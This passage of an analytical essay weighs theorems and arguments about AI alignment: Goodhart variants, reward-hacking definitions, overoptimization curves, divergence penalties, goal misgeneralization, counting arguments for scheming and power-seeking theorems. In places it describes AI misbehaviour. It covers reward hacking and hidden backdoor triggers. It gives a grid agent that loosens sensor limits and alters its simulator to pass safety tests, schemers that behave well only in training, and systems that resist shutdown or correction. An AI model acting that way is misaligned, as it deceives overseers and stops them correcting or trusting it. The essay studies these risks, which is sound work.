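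Mattsson and colleagues suggest several ways to relax the theorem's conditions. Companies can vet their users, as some already do for their newest models. A chatbot can give less precise advice, or ask follow-up questions that a real victim could answer more easily than a bully. But attackers can imitate victims, and customers prefer precise advice. Even a perfectly aligned AI would face this trade-off, as does a locksmith who teaches an evening class. The theorem therefore limits how useful a public adviser can be without also helping some criminals, but it doesn't show that alignment is impossible.

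### Cheap proofs

Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a more hopeful approach in 2024, called Guaranteed Safe AI. Großmann describes it as combining a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. The specification defines what must not happen, and the verifier provides a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification, for example a proven limit on the probability of a violation.

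A strong objection to such plans has been that machine-checked proofs take so much labor to write. Georges Gonthier's team spent about six years on a computer-checked proof of the odd order theorem, a result about finite groups, and finished in 2012. The objection is getting weaker as AI systems take over more of this work.

Making proofs easier to produce should help most with the ordinary software around a model, such as permission programs and operating systems, and may help less with the model itself. Gonthier's team worked from a proof that mathematicians had already written on paper. Nobody has a paper proof that a language model is honest, and a short one may not exist even if the model is honest. If NP and coNP are different classes, as most computer scientists believe, some safe networks have no short proof that they are safe.

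A better prover also doesn't supply the specification. Fermat's Last Theorem can be stated in one line: no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. Everyone agrees on what that means, but nobody has stated "never mislead the user" as precisely. An AI could draft a specification, but people would still have to judge whether it captures what they want, because a valid proof can show that a system meets the wrong specification.

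Even when a proof is easy to produce, it does not supply an accurate world model. The proofs about ACAS Xu concern the numbers that the networks receive, not the aircraft themselves. If a faulty sensor shows a nearby plane as far away, the network outputs "clear of conflict", as the proof guarantees, and the planes may collide. Engineers can measure how often sensors fail and allow for it. For an AI that advises millions of people, the world model would have to predict how those people react, which is much harder. Guaranteed Safe AI therefore looks most promising in narrow domains where engineers already have good models.

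### When the worst case matters

The worst case in an NP-hardness result is the network that is hardest to check, which is different from the worst-case inputs that an attack on a particular network exploits. Yao treats the two together in defending worst-case analysis, arguing that a capable AI with the wrong objective will search for edge cases and so turn "every deployment into a worst-case scenario".

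That is a good reason to worry about rare bad inputs. Suppose a model reveals dangerous information in response to one prompt in a trillion. Ordinary users sending a billion random prompts a day would send one of these about once every three years. An attacker who finds one can use it every day and post it online. An AI agent that looks for ways around its own rules creates the same problem without a human attacker. In these cases a low failure rate on random tests isn't enough, and developers need either a guarantee that covers every input or a reliable safeguard outside the model.

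It is a weaker reason to expect networks to be hard to check, though they will be if somebody builds them that way. Yao notes that a hidden trigger can rely on cryptography, so that detecting it would be as hard as breaking the cryptography. A government that buys a model from a supplier it doesn't trust therefore can't count on verification. But a developer who wants to verify its own network can choose a design and a training method that make checking easier. Gowal and colleagues (2018), whose interval method Agarwal used, trained networks so that a verifier could certify them. Similarly, Sudoku is NP-complete on grids of arbitrary size, but newspapers can still print puzzles that people solve easily.

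Developers have mostly designed today's language models neither to resist checking nor to make it easy. The NP-hardness theorems don't rule out a capable model designed to be checkable. The lack of a usable definition of honesty or harm is a bigger obstacle, because without one even a fast verifier has nothing to check.

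## Optimization pressure on an imperfect objective

Developers have no usable definition of honesty or harm, so they train AI systems on something they can measure, such as the score that a reward network gives each answer. Many researchers expect such proxies to fail when a system optimizes them hard. They often cite Goodhart's law, usually stated today as the claim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The law goes back to a 1975 remark by the economist Charles Goodhart that statistical patterns tend to break down when people use them for control.

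Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four ways this can happen:

- Regressional: the proxy equals the goal plus some noise, so selecting for a high proxy also selects for noise. A company that hires the applicants with the best test scores gets people who are good but were also lucky that day.
- Extremal: extreme values of the proxy occur in conditions where the old relationship no longer holds. A wind gauge may read too low in winds beyond its design limit, so its readings stop predicting damage.
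- Causal: somebody intervenes in a way that breaks the link between proxy and goal. A teacher who changes students' grades raises the grades without teaching anyone anything.
- Adversarial: somebody with other aims exploits the measure. In a story about colonial India, British officials offer a reward for dead cobras, and people breed cobras to collect it.

The causal variant can arise in training even if nobody tampers with anything. *On the strength of goodhart's law* (Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi) describes three causal structures, including a hidden common cause, in which a model that does not account for the structure can optimize a proxy that no longer matches the goal.

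Of the variants, Manheim and Garrabrant call only regressional error unavoidable, because any inexact measure contains some noise. It is usually the mildest variant. The applicants with the highest scores are still better than average, just not as good as their scores suggest. An argument that optimization must end in harm therefore has to rely on one of the other variants or on an unusually bad kind of noise.

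The argument runs as follows:

1. Any objective that developers can write down or learn from data is only a proxy for what people want.
2. Optimizing a proxy hard enough makes things worse by people's own standards.
3. Capable AI systems optimize hard, and developers keep making them more capable.
4. So sufficiently capable AI systems will end up working against what people want.

Premise 1 is hard to dispute for broad targets. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) points out that human feedback reduces many values to one number, that feedback from an AI judge inherits the judge's blind spots, and that automatic checks reward a right answer regardless of how the model reached it. A valid proof and a fabricated argument can get the same score. Some narrow targets are exceptions, such as a rule against deleting files without permission. Most of the theorems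 concern premise 2.

### When a proxy can mislead

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare how a proxy and the true reward rank policies. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random. They call the proxy hackable if some policy A does better than some policy B on the proxy but worse on the true reward, and unhackable otherwise.

In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning only the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms but is worth less to the owner. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, as long as the robot either cleans a room or leaves it, with nothing in between.

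That changes if the robot can act at random. Cleaning only the attic scores 1 on the proxy and is worth 1. Cleaning the kitchen every time and the attic half the time scores 0.5 but is worth 1.5, so the proxy is now hackable.

The general theorem applies to any set of policies that contains an open set, which roughly means it includes some policy and every small variation on it. On such a set, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all the policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. This is because a policy's value is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation. If two such sums don't increase in exactly the same direction, some small change to the policy raises one and lowers the other.

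The result for finite sets is much milder. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the original statement by adding a missing condition. For any true reward and any finite set of policies whose action frequencies don't all lie on a single line, there is an unhackable proxy that isn't constant and doesn't simply copy the true ranking. If the frequencies do lie on a line, any non-constant reward either rises or falls along it, so two such rewards rank the policies either the same way or in reverse.

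The same paper considers agents that plan with an imperfect model of the world instead of an imperfect reward. On large sets of policies, the model will again almost always rank some pair in the wrong order. Restricting the agent to a finite set of policies no longer guarantees that a safe approximation exists, but the paper does find a limit on how far ahead an agent can plan while keeping such mistakes small.

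Both results concern whether a bad pair of policies exists, but an optimizer may never move from the better policy to the worse one. A robot that maximizes the reward for the attic and the bedroom may leave the kitchen dirty, but it still achieves two-thirds of what its owner wants. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is conservative, and suggest studying when a hackable proxy is safe under limited optimization. The theorem rules out a proxy that is safe against every possible change of policy, which is more safety than people need.

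### Qualities that the proxy leaves out

In 2020 Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell studied how bad outcomes can get when a proxy omits some of what people value. According to a summary by Skalse and colleagues, optimizing such a proxy can make the true reward arbitrarily low if each extra unit of a good thing adds less value than the last and requires giving up more of the others.

Suppose a system divides two units of resources between two goods, *a* and *b*, and people's utility is ln *a* + ln *b*. An equal split gives a utility of 0. If the proxy rewards only *a*, the system keeps moving resources away from *b*. When *b* is down to 0.01, utility is about −3.9, and it falls without limit as *b* approaches zero. But if utility is √*a* + √*b*, the same process only lowers it from 2 to about 1.4. The harm depends on whether people can do without the neglected good. Clean air is more like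 the first case, because nothing makes up for having none.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also assume that improving one quality always uses resources that could have improved another. This is often false in practice. An assistant that gets better at understanding questions can become more accurate and more polite at the same time.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, claim that reward hacking is a "structural equilibrium, not a correctable bug". In their model, a system divides limited effort among *N* qualities of its work, and the evaluation covers only *K* of them. If people give a quality the weight *w* and the evaluation gives it the weight *r*, the system acts as if its weight were

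λ*r* + (1 − λ)*w* for a measured quality, and (1 − λ)*w* for an unmeasured one.

Here λ, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly the evaluation drives behavior. Unmeasured qualities get too little effort, and the result is worse than the best possible one.

This is correct, but the loss can be small. Suppose two qualities matter equally, and each is worth the square root of the effort spent on it. If the evaluation measures only one of them, *r* and *w* are both 1, and λ is 0.5, the system spends 80% of its effort on the measured quality and 20% on the other. People then get about 5% less than they would from an equal split, and nearly every human employee also falls short of the optimum in this sense.

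Wang and Huang also argue that the problem grows "without bound" as systems get more tools. Each tool adds a quality to check, such as whether the system used the tool properly, and many pairs of tools add another. Ten tools form 45 pairs, and a hundred form 4,950. If spending on evaluation grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools, the share of qualities it covers falls toward zero.

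The proof then assumes that lower coverage always means more distortion, which is false even in Wang and Huang's own model. Suppose there are 1,000 qualities and the evaluation measures only one, with the other assumptions unchanged. The loss drops to about 0.05%, because the system has only one measured quality to divert effort to. If the evaluation rewards that quality a thousand times as strongly, the loss is about 94%. The loss therefore depends on both how much the evaluation covers and how strongly it rewards what it measures. Wang and Huang also conjecture, without a complete proof, that beyond some level of capability a system gains more from making its work hard to evaluate than from doing it well.

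### How common large errors are

The effect of strong selection depends on how often the proxy is wrong by a large amount. Let *V* be the true value of an outcome and *X* an independent error, so that the proxy score is *U* = *V* + *X*. Suppose *V* follows a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with an average of 0. If we pick an outcome with a score of *u*, how much true value should we expect?

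If *X* is also standard normal, the two contribute equally, and the expected value of *V* is *u*/2. Selecting for a higher score therefore always raises the expected value of *V*, although half of the apparent gain is error. If *X* follows a Laplace distribution of scale 1, large errors are more common. At high scores, multiplying the two probability densities gives a bell curve for *V* centered on 1, so the expected value of *V* levels off at 1. If *X* follows a Cauchy distribution, very large errors are far more common still. An extreme score is then almost certainly due to error, so it provides almost no information about *V*.

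| Distribution of the error | Expected *V* at a score of 2 | At 10 | At 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1 | 5 | 50 |
| Laplace | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Cauchy | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.02 |

Thomas Kwa and colleagues proved general versions of these results in 2024. A distribution has a heavy tail if large values become rare more slowly than in an exponential distribution. If the error has a heavy tail and the true value has a sufficiently lighter one, very strong selection produces no gain in true value. If the error's tail is lighter than exponential, the expected true value grows without limit as selection gets stronger. They call the loss of all gains "catastrophic Goodhart", although in this model it leaves people no worse off than if they had not selected. When they measured the tails of existing reward networks, the errors looked light-tailed.

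The assumption that error is independent of value is doubtful for AI. An answer that manipulates its reader may score highly because of the same manipulation that makes it harmful. Dependence can spoil the favorable case even without manipulation. Suppose the error is normal with a standard deviation of 2 when *V* is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The expected value then levels off at 1 as the score *u* rises. If the same error applied to every outcome, the expected value would be *u*/5 and keep growing. Removing the error from the best outcomes makes strong selection less useful, because those outcomes no longer get the large positive errors that would put them at the top.

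In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) base a pessimistic argument on related theorems by El-Mahdi El-Mhamdi, Lê-Nguyên Hoang and Adrien Majka. The theorems describe how the correlation between the proxy and the goal changes among outcomes with ever higher proxy scores. In the weak form of Goodhart's law, the correlation falls to zero and further optimization is useless. In the strong form, it becomes negative and further optimization lowers the expected value of the goal, in some cases without limit. In the families of distributions studied, the result gets worse as the tail of the proxy's error gets heavier relative to the goal's.

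Maier and colleagues consider the strong form a "plausible default" for general-purpose AI, because errors can grow in any of the many respects that the proxy doesn't constrain. But the theorems don't establish which form applies to a real AI system, and Maier and colleagues say that nobody can measure the relevant tails because nobody can write down the goal. This uncertainty is a good reason for caution, but it isn't evidence that the errors are heavy-tailed.

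They add that training never fully achieves even the objective it uses, because networks, data and computing time are all limited. This shortfall is a second source of error, but it also slightly weakens premise 3, because a system that falls short of its objective optimizes that objective less strongly.

### The rise and fall of true reward

In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured how optimization affects a language model. They let a large "gold" reward network stand in for people, trained smaller reward networks on its judgments, and then optimized the language model against the smaller networks. They measured how far the model had moved by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. To compute it, take each answer the model gives, find how many times likelier that answer is than under the original model, and average the logarithm of this ratio. With *d* for the square root of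 the KL divergence, the change in the gold score closely followed

R(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*)

when they generated several answers and kept the one with the highest proxy score, and

R(*d*) = *d*(α − β ln *d*)

when they used reinforcement learning. The constants α and β depended on the reward network. The first curve peaks at *d* = α/2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The second peaks at *d* = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance. The proxy score kept rising after the gold score had begun to fall.

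Larger reward networks produced higher gold scores. A larger language model gained less from optimization but didn't overoptimize more. In 2024 Rafael Rafailov and colleagues found the same rise and fall in models that learned directly from comparisons, without a separate reward network. Their larger models did better for the same KL divergence. The largest had about seven billion parameters, which is small by today's standards, so these curves are weak evidence about the most capable systems.

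Wang, Tian and colleagues, by contrast, offer a hypothesis to explain "why reward hacking gets worse as models get smarter". The two views are compatible, because a stronger optimizer finds more of a proxy's flaws, but there are fewer to find when the evaluator is stronger too. Whether reward hacking gets worse therefore depends largely on which of the two improves faster.

The decline can also be abrupt. Skalse and colleagues describe experiments by Alexander Pan and colleagues in which optimizing hand-written proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. In some settings, the true reward rose with the proxy and then suddenly collapsed.

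Maier and colleagues conclude that, because nobody can tell in advance where the peak lies, developers need a firm limit on optimization, such as stopping training early or restricting the model's size. Their argument is therefore conditional, because they accept that such a limit would contain the risk. Developers may also be able to find the peak during training by collecting new human ratings of the outputs and stopping when these no longer improve. But this works only if people can still judge the outputs and passing the peak does no irreversible harm.

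### Limits on how far a system may move

Premise 2 concerns optimization that is "hard enough", but developers can limit how hard a system optimizes. In 2016 Jessica Taylor proposed a system that does this, called a quantilizer. It takes the actions that some trusted reference policy might choose, ranks them by the proxy, and picks at random from the top 1%. So it can't take any action more than 100 times as often as the reference policy does. If the reference policy causes a disaster once in a billion actions, the quantilizer does so at most once in ten million.

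In RLHF, developers usually subtract from the reward a penalty proportional to the trained model's KL divergence from the original model. This is a weaker safeguard than it looks. If the trained model does something 1% of the time that the original would do once in a trillion times, the KL divergence is only about 0.2, so the penalty is small. Kwa and colleagues proved that if the reward's error has a heavy tail, a model can get an arbitrarily high score at a tiny KL divergence while being no more useful than the original.

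*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proposes using the χ² (chi-squared) divergence instead. This averages the ratio itself rather than its logarithm and then subtracts 1, which gives about 100 million in the same example. The paper also compares how often the two policies reach each situation, not just what they do there.

Laidlaw and colleagues base their theory on how people choose proxies. A traffic planner might reward self-driving cars for the average speed on a road, because in ordinary traffic higher speeds are associated with shorter journeys. Cars that maximize average speed might block the on-ramps, which ordinary drivers don't do. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore require only that the proxy correlate with the true reward under the reference policy, which in this example is ordinary driving. They count a proxy as hacked if optimizing it yields less true reward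 than the reference policy gets.

To see what this guarantees, measure both rewards in standard deviations above the reference policy's average, and let *r* be their correlation. The true reward is then *r* times the proxy plus √(1 − *r*²) times a remainder that is uncorrelated with the proxy. The new policy may do badly on the remainder, but the χ² divergence limits how badly. If its average proxy reward is *p*, it certainly gets more true reward than the reference policy when

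*p* > √(1 − *r*²) √χ².

Suppose a chatbot's proxy scores follow a normal distribution and correlate with true quality at 0.8. If it gives only answers from the best fifth by proxy score, χ² is 4 and *p* is 1.4. This exceeds the right-hand side, 1.2, so the answers are better on average than the original ones. If it gives only answers from the best tenth, χ² is 9 and *p* is about 1.76, just below the required 1.8, so the guarantee no longer applies. Even with a correlation of 0.99, the guarantee covers the best hundredth but not the best thousandth.

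Going further may improve the answers, but this isn't guaranteed. The method therefore suits a system that makes modest improvements on behavior people already trust. It offers much less for a superintelligence, whose value would lie in plans that no reference policy would produce. In Laidlaw and colleagues' experiments on traffic, pandemic policy, blood sugar control and RLHF, training with the χ² penalty improved on the reference policy without reward hacking.

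Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train a policy to do well on the worst true reward that has a given correlation with the proxy. In tests that included RLHF and a simple tomato-watering game, their policies did better in the worst case than those from Laidlaw and colleagues' method, and stayed competitive on the true reward. In the RLHF test, a language model with 70 million parameters supplied the proxy and one with eight billion supplied the "true" reward, so the test didn't involve what people actually want.

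Liu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose the correlation, so they tried several values and kept the one that gave the best worst-case result. They also acknowledge that the correlation does not constrain the true reward in situations the reference policy never reaches, so the true reward there could be arbitrarily bad. In their experiments, policies trained by the earlier method entered some of these situations because the network that estimated the divergence had too little training. Training that network more thoroughly greatly reduced the problem.

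### Objectives that people fix in advance

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that a sufficiently capable agent tends to cause a catastrophe if people give it an objective that is fixed in advance and depends only on outcomes. They define a catastrophe as an outcome worse than a threshold that even an agent with no training or knowledge would meet. For example, an untrained robot would just fall over, while a superintelligent robot with the wrong objective could change the world disastrously.

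Their main theorem concerns how much information about people's preferences an objective must contain to be safe. Let *V* be the safety threshold and *v* a small number that reflects how well people would fare if the agent maximized an arbitrary objective. Let *a* be the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any one chosen outcome. An objective that meets the threshold must contain at least

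(1/*a*) [*V* log₂(*V*/*v*) + (1 − *V*) log₂((1 − *V*)/(1 − *v*))]

bits of information about the true reward. The factor 1/*a* is there because the agent may be unable to achieve a given safe outcome, so the objective has to identify many alternatives.

Marklund and colleagues apply this to an agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid. If its objective penalizes outages, the agent might loosen the sensor limits that trigger protective shutdowns and alter the simulator so that its code still passes the safety tests. They estimate that describing one outcome could take terabytes and that the objective would need to cover millions or billions of outcomes, which is impractical.

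The theorem gives a much smaller number if safe outcomes are less rare. With *V* = 0.5 and *v* = 0.001, the expression in brackets is about 4 bits. If *a* is one in a billion, the total is 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte. The number depends on how much information it takes to single out some safe outcome, which can be far less than a full description of one. For example, the short sentence "The lights stay on" is true of an enormous number of outcomes.

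The theorem also assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning one reveals nothing about the others. People's preferences aren't independent, since someone who dislikes one blackout will dislike the next. A second theorem lets the agent generalize within groups of similar outcomes. Marklund and colleagues argue that this barely helps, but they assume that the outcomes in a group are either all achievable or all unachievable. A broad group such as "the grid works normally" contains both kinds. A capable agent could nearly always achieve at least one outcome in it, which would make *a* close to 1.

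A third theorem, which Marklund and colleagues call Goldilocks' law, is more encouraging. Under a mild condition, however few bits people can provide, there is a proxy that, when optimized by some limited amount, gives a better result than is possible without any knowledge. The theorem doesn't provide a way to find the right amount, and the gain may be tiny. But it means an imperfect objective can be useful if people limit how hard the system optimizes it.

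### Repairing the objective

The theorems about catastrophe don't apply if people can keep changing the objective. Marklund and colleagues suggest that an agent could take feedback as it works, ask about outcomes it is unsure of, and learn from its surroundings what people want. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found that, in their model, people can avoid the worst outcome by updating the proxy often enough, so that it rewards whatever the system has been neglecting.

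*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) describes a way to automate such updates. A person writes a reward function, and a system learns a policy that maximizes it. People then compare examples of the system's behavior with examples from a reference policy. A neural network learns a correction to the reward from these comparisons, the system trains on the corrected reward, and the cycle repeats. The method leaves the reward unchanged where it already matches people's choices. Where it doesn't, the method mainly lowers the reward for the behavior people rejected, because most known cases of reward hacking involve rewards that are too high.

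On reward-hacking benchmarks, the method matched or beat the alternatives, and it needed far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. A few corrections can be enough because the original reward is often right about most situations. However, a mathematical model of human choice generated the comparisons using the true reward. Real people make mistakes that this model doesn't capture, and a capable system might learn to produce behavior that only looks good to them.

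Repair by feedback also requires someone to notice the bad behavior before it does lasting damage. People can let a simulated grid black out many times while they correct the agent's objective, but they can't do that to a real city. The electricity company could have engineers review the agent's proposed changes before they take effect. The engineers would catch loosened sensor limits, but they might miss a subtler flaw spread over thousands of changes. Maier and colleagues also expect strongly optimized agents to resist correction. If they're right, people could no longer rely on repair for the most capable systems.

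## Whether training must produce the wrong goals

Even if a reward matched exactly what developers wanted, a system trained on it could still pursue something else, because different goals can lead to the same good behavior on the training examples. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues showed this with CoinRun, a video game in which an agent earned a reward for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent ignored it and ran to the end of the level. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) uses the game to illustrate goal misgeneralization, in which a system stays competent in a new situation but pursues a goal its developers didn't intend.

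The CoinRun experiment shows that training can produce the wrong goal even when the reward is right. Some researchers argue that training a capable system will almost surely give it the wrong goal. They point to human evolution, the number of goals that fit the training data, and the usefulness of power for almost any goal.

### Human evolution as a precedent

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the evolutionary argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, they direct it against the intuition that developers who keep selecting AIs for friendly responses will end up with friendly AIs. It runs roughly as follows:

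1. Natural selection favored genes whose carriers left more descendants.
2. People didn't evolve a desire to spread their genes. They evolved desires for things like sugar and sex, which led to descendants in the environment of the time.
3. With better technology, people began to satisfy these desires in ways that leave no descendants. Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, lists the book's examples, which include sucralose and sex with contraception.
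4. Developers select networks for good performance in training, so an AI system will likewise come to want things that merely went along with good performance.
5. Once the system is powerful enough to get those things in new ways, it will do so at people's expense.

On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares said that a small difference in the training environment "turned into a big difference when we had a technological upgrade".

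Soares also uses human history to support a prediction he named the "sharp left turn" in 2022. He expects that at some point an AI system's abilities will start to generalize to many areas at once, but its alignment won't. Human brains have changed little in the past fifty thousand years, yet in that time people went from stone tools to spacecraft, and many chose to have few children or none, even though evolution had selected for reproduction. Soares explains this difference by arguing that experience corrects mistaken beliefs but not unintended goals. An engineer with a false theory of bridges will see the bridge fall down, but if the theory is right, the bridge will stand whatever the engineer wanted it for.

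### Where the comparison breaks down

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that this analogy compares training with the wrong process. Natural selection acts on genes, which carry instructions for growing a brain and some crude signals for what it finds rewarding. The brain then learns for a lifetime, and most of what it has learned is lost when the person dies. Training changes a network's weights directly, and developers keep the result, so it is more like a single person's learning than like evolution. On this view, a child who eats ice cream finds it rewarding and learns to like it, as one would expect from training, so ice cream isn't an example of a goal that failed to generalize. Our ancestors, who never tasted it, were different learners with different experiences.

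Pope explains the explosion of human abilities in a similar way. Once people could pass on much of what they learned, knowledge accumulated over the generations. AI developers already keep what their networks learn, so they have no comparable bottleneck to remove. The contrast is slightly overstated, because some other animals also learn from their elders. Even if Pope is right, this removes only one reason to expect a sudden jump in ability. A new algorithm or AI systems that do AI research could still cause one.

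A jump in ability also wouldn't break alignment by itself. If a system already aims to do what people intend, it should get better at this as it comes to understand them better. The jump is dangerous when the system's goal only resembles the intended one, because greater ability takes the system into situations where the two goals differ. The sharp left turn therefore requires a goal that was already slightly wrong before the jump.

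Developers can also watch what a system does and retrain it, whereas natural selection has no foresight. Our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so none of them could have wanted it for its own sake, but a language model has processed a great deal of text about honesty before anyone trains it to be honest.

Defenders of the analogy can answer that developers, like natural selection, can't reward or penalize behavior in situations that don't exist yet, such as those in which an AI has technology that nobody has invented. In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, also objects to Pope's standard of evidence. He argues that if we had to ignore every precedent whose mechanism we understand and which doesn't directly apply to AI, we would have to throw out most arguments from precedent. In the discussion of Mowshowitz's post, Pope replied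 that two cases can look alike but have completely different causes, in which case we can learn nothing about one from the outcome of the other.

Pope's reply seems right as a general rule, but evolution is still relevant. Natural selection and training both select for behavior in one environment and leave open what the resulting creature or system will want in another. This similarity supports the possibility of wrong goals, though CoinRun demonstrates it more directly. To conclude that wrong goals are the default, Yudkowsky and Soares need to assume that an AI's goals are close to a random draw from everything that went along with success in training, with little pull toward the intended goal. Human evolution is a single case, so it can't show that training must produce wrong goals, and its results are mixed. People use contraception, but most parents also love their children, and natural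 selection favored that love for the same reason as the taste for sugar. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* criticizes the book for offering the analogy in place of clearly stated, testable premises.

### Counting the goals that fit

Another argument does not rely on precedent. *Counting arguments in AI safety* describes its general form: if we draw from a space that contains many more Xs than Ys, then "absent any strong reason to expect Ys", we are much more likely to get an X. Here the Ys are goals compatible with human survival, which are a tiny fraction of possible goals.

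But training makes some goals more likely than others, so a careful version of the argument counts only the goals that fit the training data. The most debated version, from a report by the AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith, concerns scheming, in which an AI behaves well during training so it can gain power later. A schemer could have almost any long-term goal, since almost any such goal gives it a reason to behave well for now. Far fewer goals would make a system behave well for the reasons its developers intended.

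Scheming is harder to rule out than the mistake in CoinRun. Developers can put the coin in different places during training, and then an agent that runs to the end of the level loses reward. Varying the examples this way doesn't expose a competent schemer, because it behaves well on the new ones too. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) adds that this good behavior would earn high reward, so training would reinforce the goals that led to it.

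Belrose and Pope (2024) object in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that the same reasoning would predict that neural networks never generalize at all. Suppose a network has to label strings of ten bits as 0 or 1. There are 1,024 such strings, and the training data give the right labels for 100 of them. The other 924 labels could be anything, so 2⁹²⁴ labelings fit the data, and only one of them is right everywhere. If training picked one at random, the network would label about half of the new strings correctly. Its chance of getting more than 60% right would be less than one in a billion. Yet trained networks regularly do far better on new examples when the labels follow a pattern, so training doesn't pick at random.

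Belrose and Pope also reject the principle of indifference, the rule that we should give possibilities equal probability when we have no reason to think one more likely. Its results depend on how we divide the possibilities. If we divide them into an honest AI and a dishonest one, the rule gives honesty a probability of 1/2. If we then split dishonest into dishonest for money and dishonest for power, the probability of honesty drops to 1/3, although we have learned nothing new about the AI.

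One reply is to count settings of a network's weights instead. Training searches through these settings, and an enormous number of them can produce the same labeling. If simple labelings correspond to many more settings than complicated ones do, a random setting that fits the data will probably generalize well. This explains why networks don't behave like the random labeler, but it also allows a new counting argument about which goals correspond to the most settings.

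Researchers often approximate such a count by giving simpler goals more weight. Suppose every extra bit needed to describe a goal halves its probability. If the intended goal takes 20 bits more to describe than "get a high score", it is about a million times less likely. If it takes 20 bits less than each of its rivals, about a million rivals together would match its probability. The conclusion therefore depends on how long these descriptions are inside a trained network, which nobody knows. A schemer's final goal could be very simple, but the network would also need the machinery to work out that it should behave well for now. The intended goal sounds complicated in English, but a language model that already has the relevant concepts might need only a few bits to point to them.

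Another reply is that overfitting, in which a model fits its training data but fails on new cases, was a problem until researchers learned how to limit it. Before then, the counting argument would have been a reasonable warning. Perhaps scheming is a similar problem that nobody has yet solved. This is a fair point, but it implies that the right methods can prevent scheming even if most of the possible models that do well in training are schemers.

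The counting argument therefore shows that good behavior in training doesn't prove that a system has the intended goal. To show that wrong goals are the default, we would also need good reason to think that training, given how it works, is more likely to produce a wrong goal than the intended one. Even then, the intended goal would have some probability, so the argument can't show that wrong goals are inevitable. Belrose and Pope would object even to a version that accounts for how training works, because they doubt that a network has a goal separate from the behavior it has learned.

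### Power as a means to most ends

A wrong goal, such as making slightly too many paperclips, might be harmless in itself. But in 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that AI systems with very different goals would share certain subgoals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed this into the thesis of instrumental convergence. His examples of shared subgoals include self-preservation, keeping one's present goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. For instance, a robot whose goal is to fetch coffee can't do so if it's switched off, so it has a reason to prevent that even if it doesn't value its own existence.

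Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, points out that the instrumental convergence thesis conflates two claims, that power would be valuable to have and that it would be rational to pursue. A billion dollars would help most people get what they want, but most don't try to become billionaires, because they have better uses for their time and would probably fail. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, adds that an argument for catastrophe needs an even stronger claim, that many agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Thorstad would benefit from more money but wouldn't rob a bank, even if certain to get away with it, because other things matter too.

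*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes the claim about keeping one's goals. It argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals, because an agent that drops a goal no longer has it and so isn't failing to pursue any goal it has. But an agent that plans ahead decides whether to drop a goal while it still has it, and can foresee that dropping the goal will make achieving it less likely.

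### What "most reward functions" means

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned the informal idea into theorems. They measure the power of a state *s* by how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible rewards:

Power(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(*s*) − R(*s*)]

R(*s*) is the immediate reward for being in state *s*, and V*(*s*) is the highest total reward the agent can expect from that state onward. E is the average over possible reward functions. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. When γ is close to 1, power is roughly the best long-run reward per step the agent can get.

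Suppose a robot can either switch itself off for good or walk to an attic, a bedroom or a kitchen and stay there. Only long-run reward counts, so the walk doesn't reduce the robot's reward. If the reward for each of the four states is a random number between 0 and 1, a robot that is off gets 1/2 on average. A robot that can still choose a room gets 3/4 on average, the expected maximum of three such numbers, so it has more power.

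Suppose a reward function gives 7 for being off, 4 for the attic, 2 for the bedroom and 0 for the kitchen. The best policy is to switch off. But there are 24 ways to assign these four numbers to the four states, and only 6 of them give the 7 to being off. In the other 18, the robot does best by staying on. The same is true of any four different numbers, and with 99 rooms the robot would do best by staying on in 99% of the arrangements.

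When Turner and colleagues write that "most" reward functions favor keeping options open, they are counting all the ways to rearrange a reward function's values among the states. Under the theorem's conditions, for every reward function, at least as many of these arrangements favor the larger set of options as favor the smaller one. The count weights every arrangement equally, so it doesn't measure the probability that a developer will choose a given reward or that training will produce a given goal.
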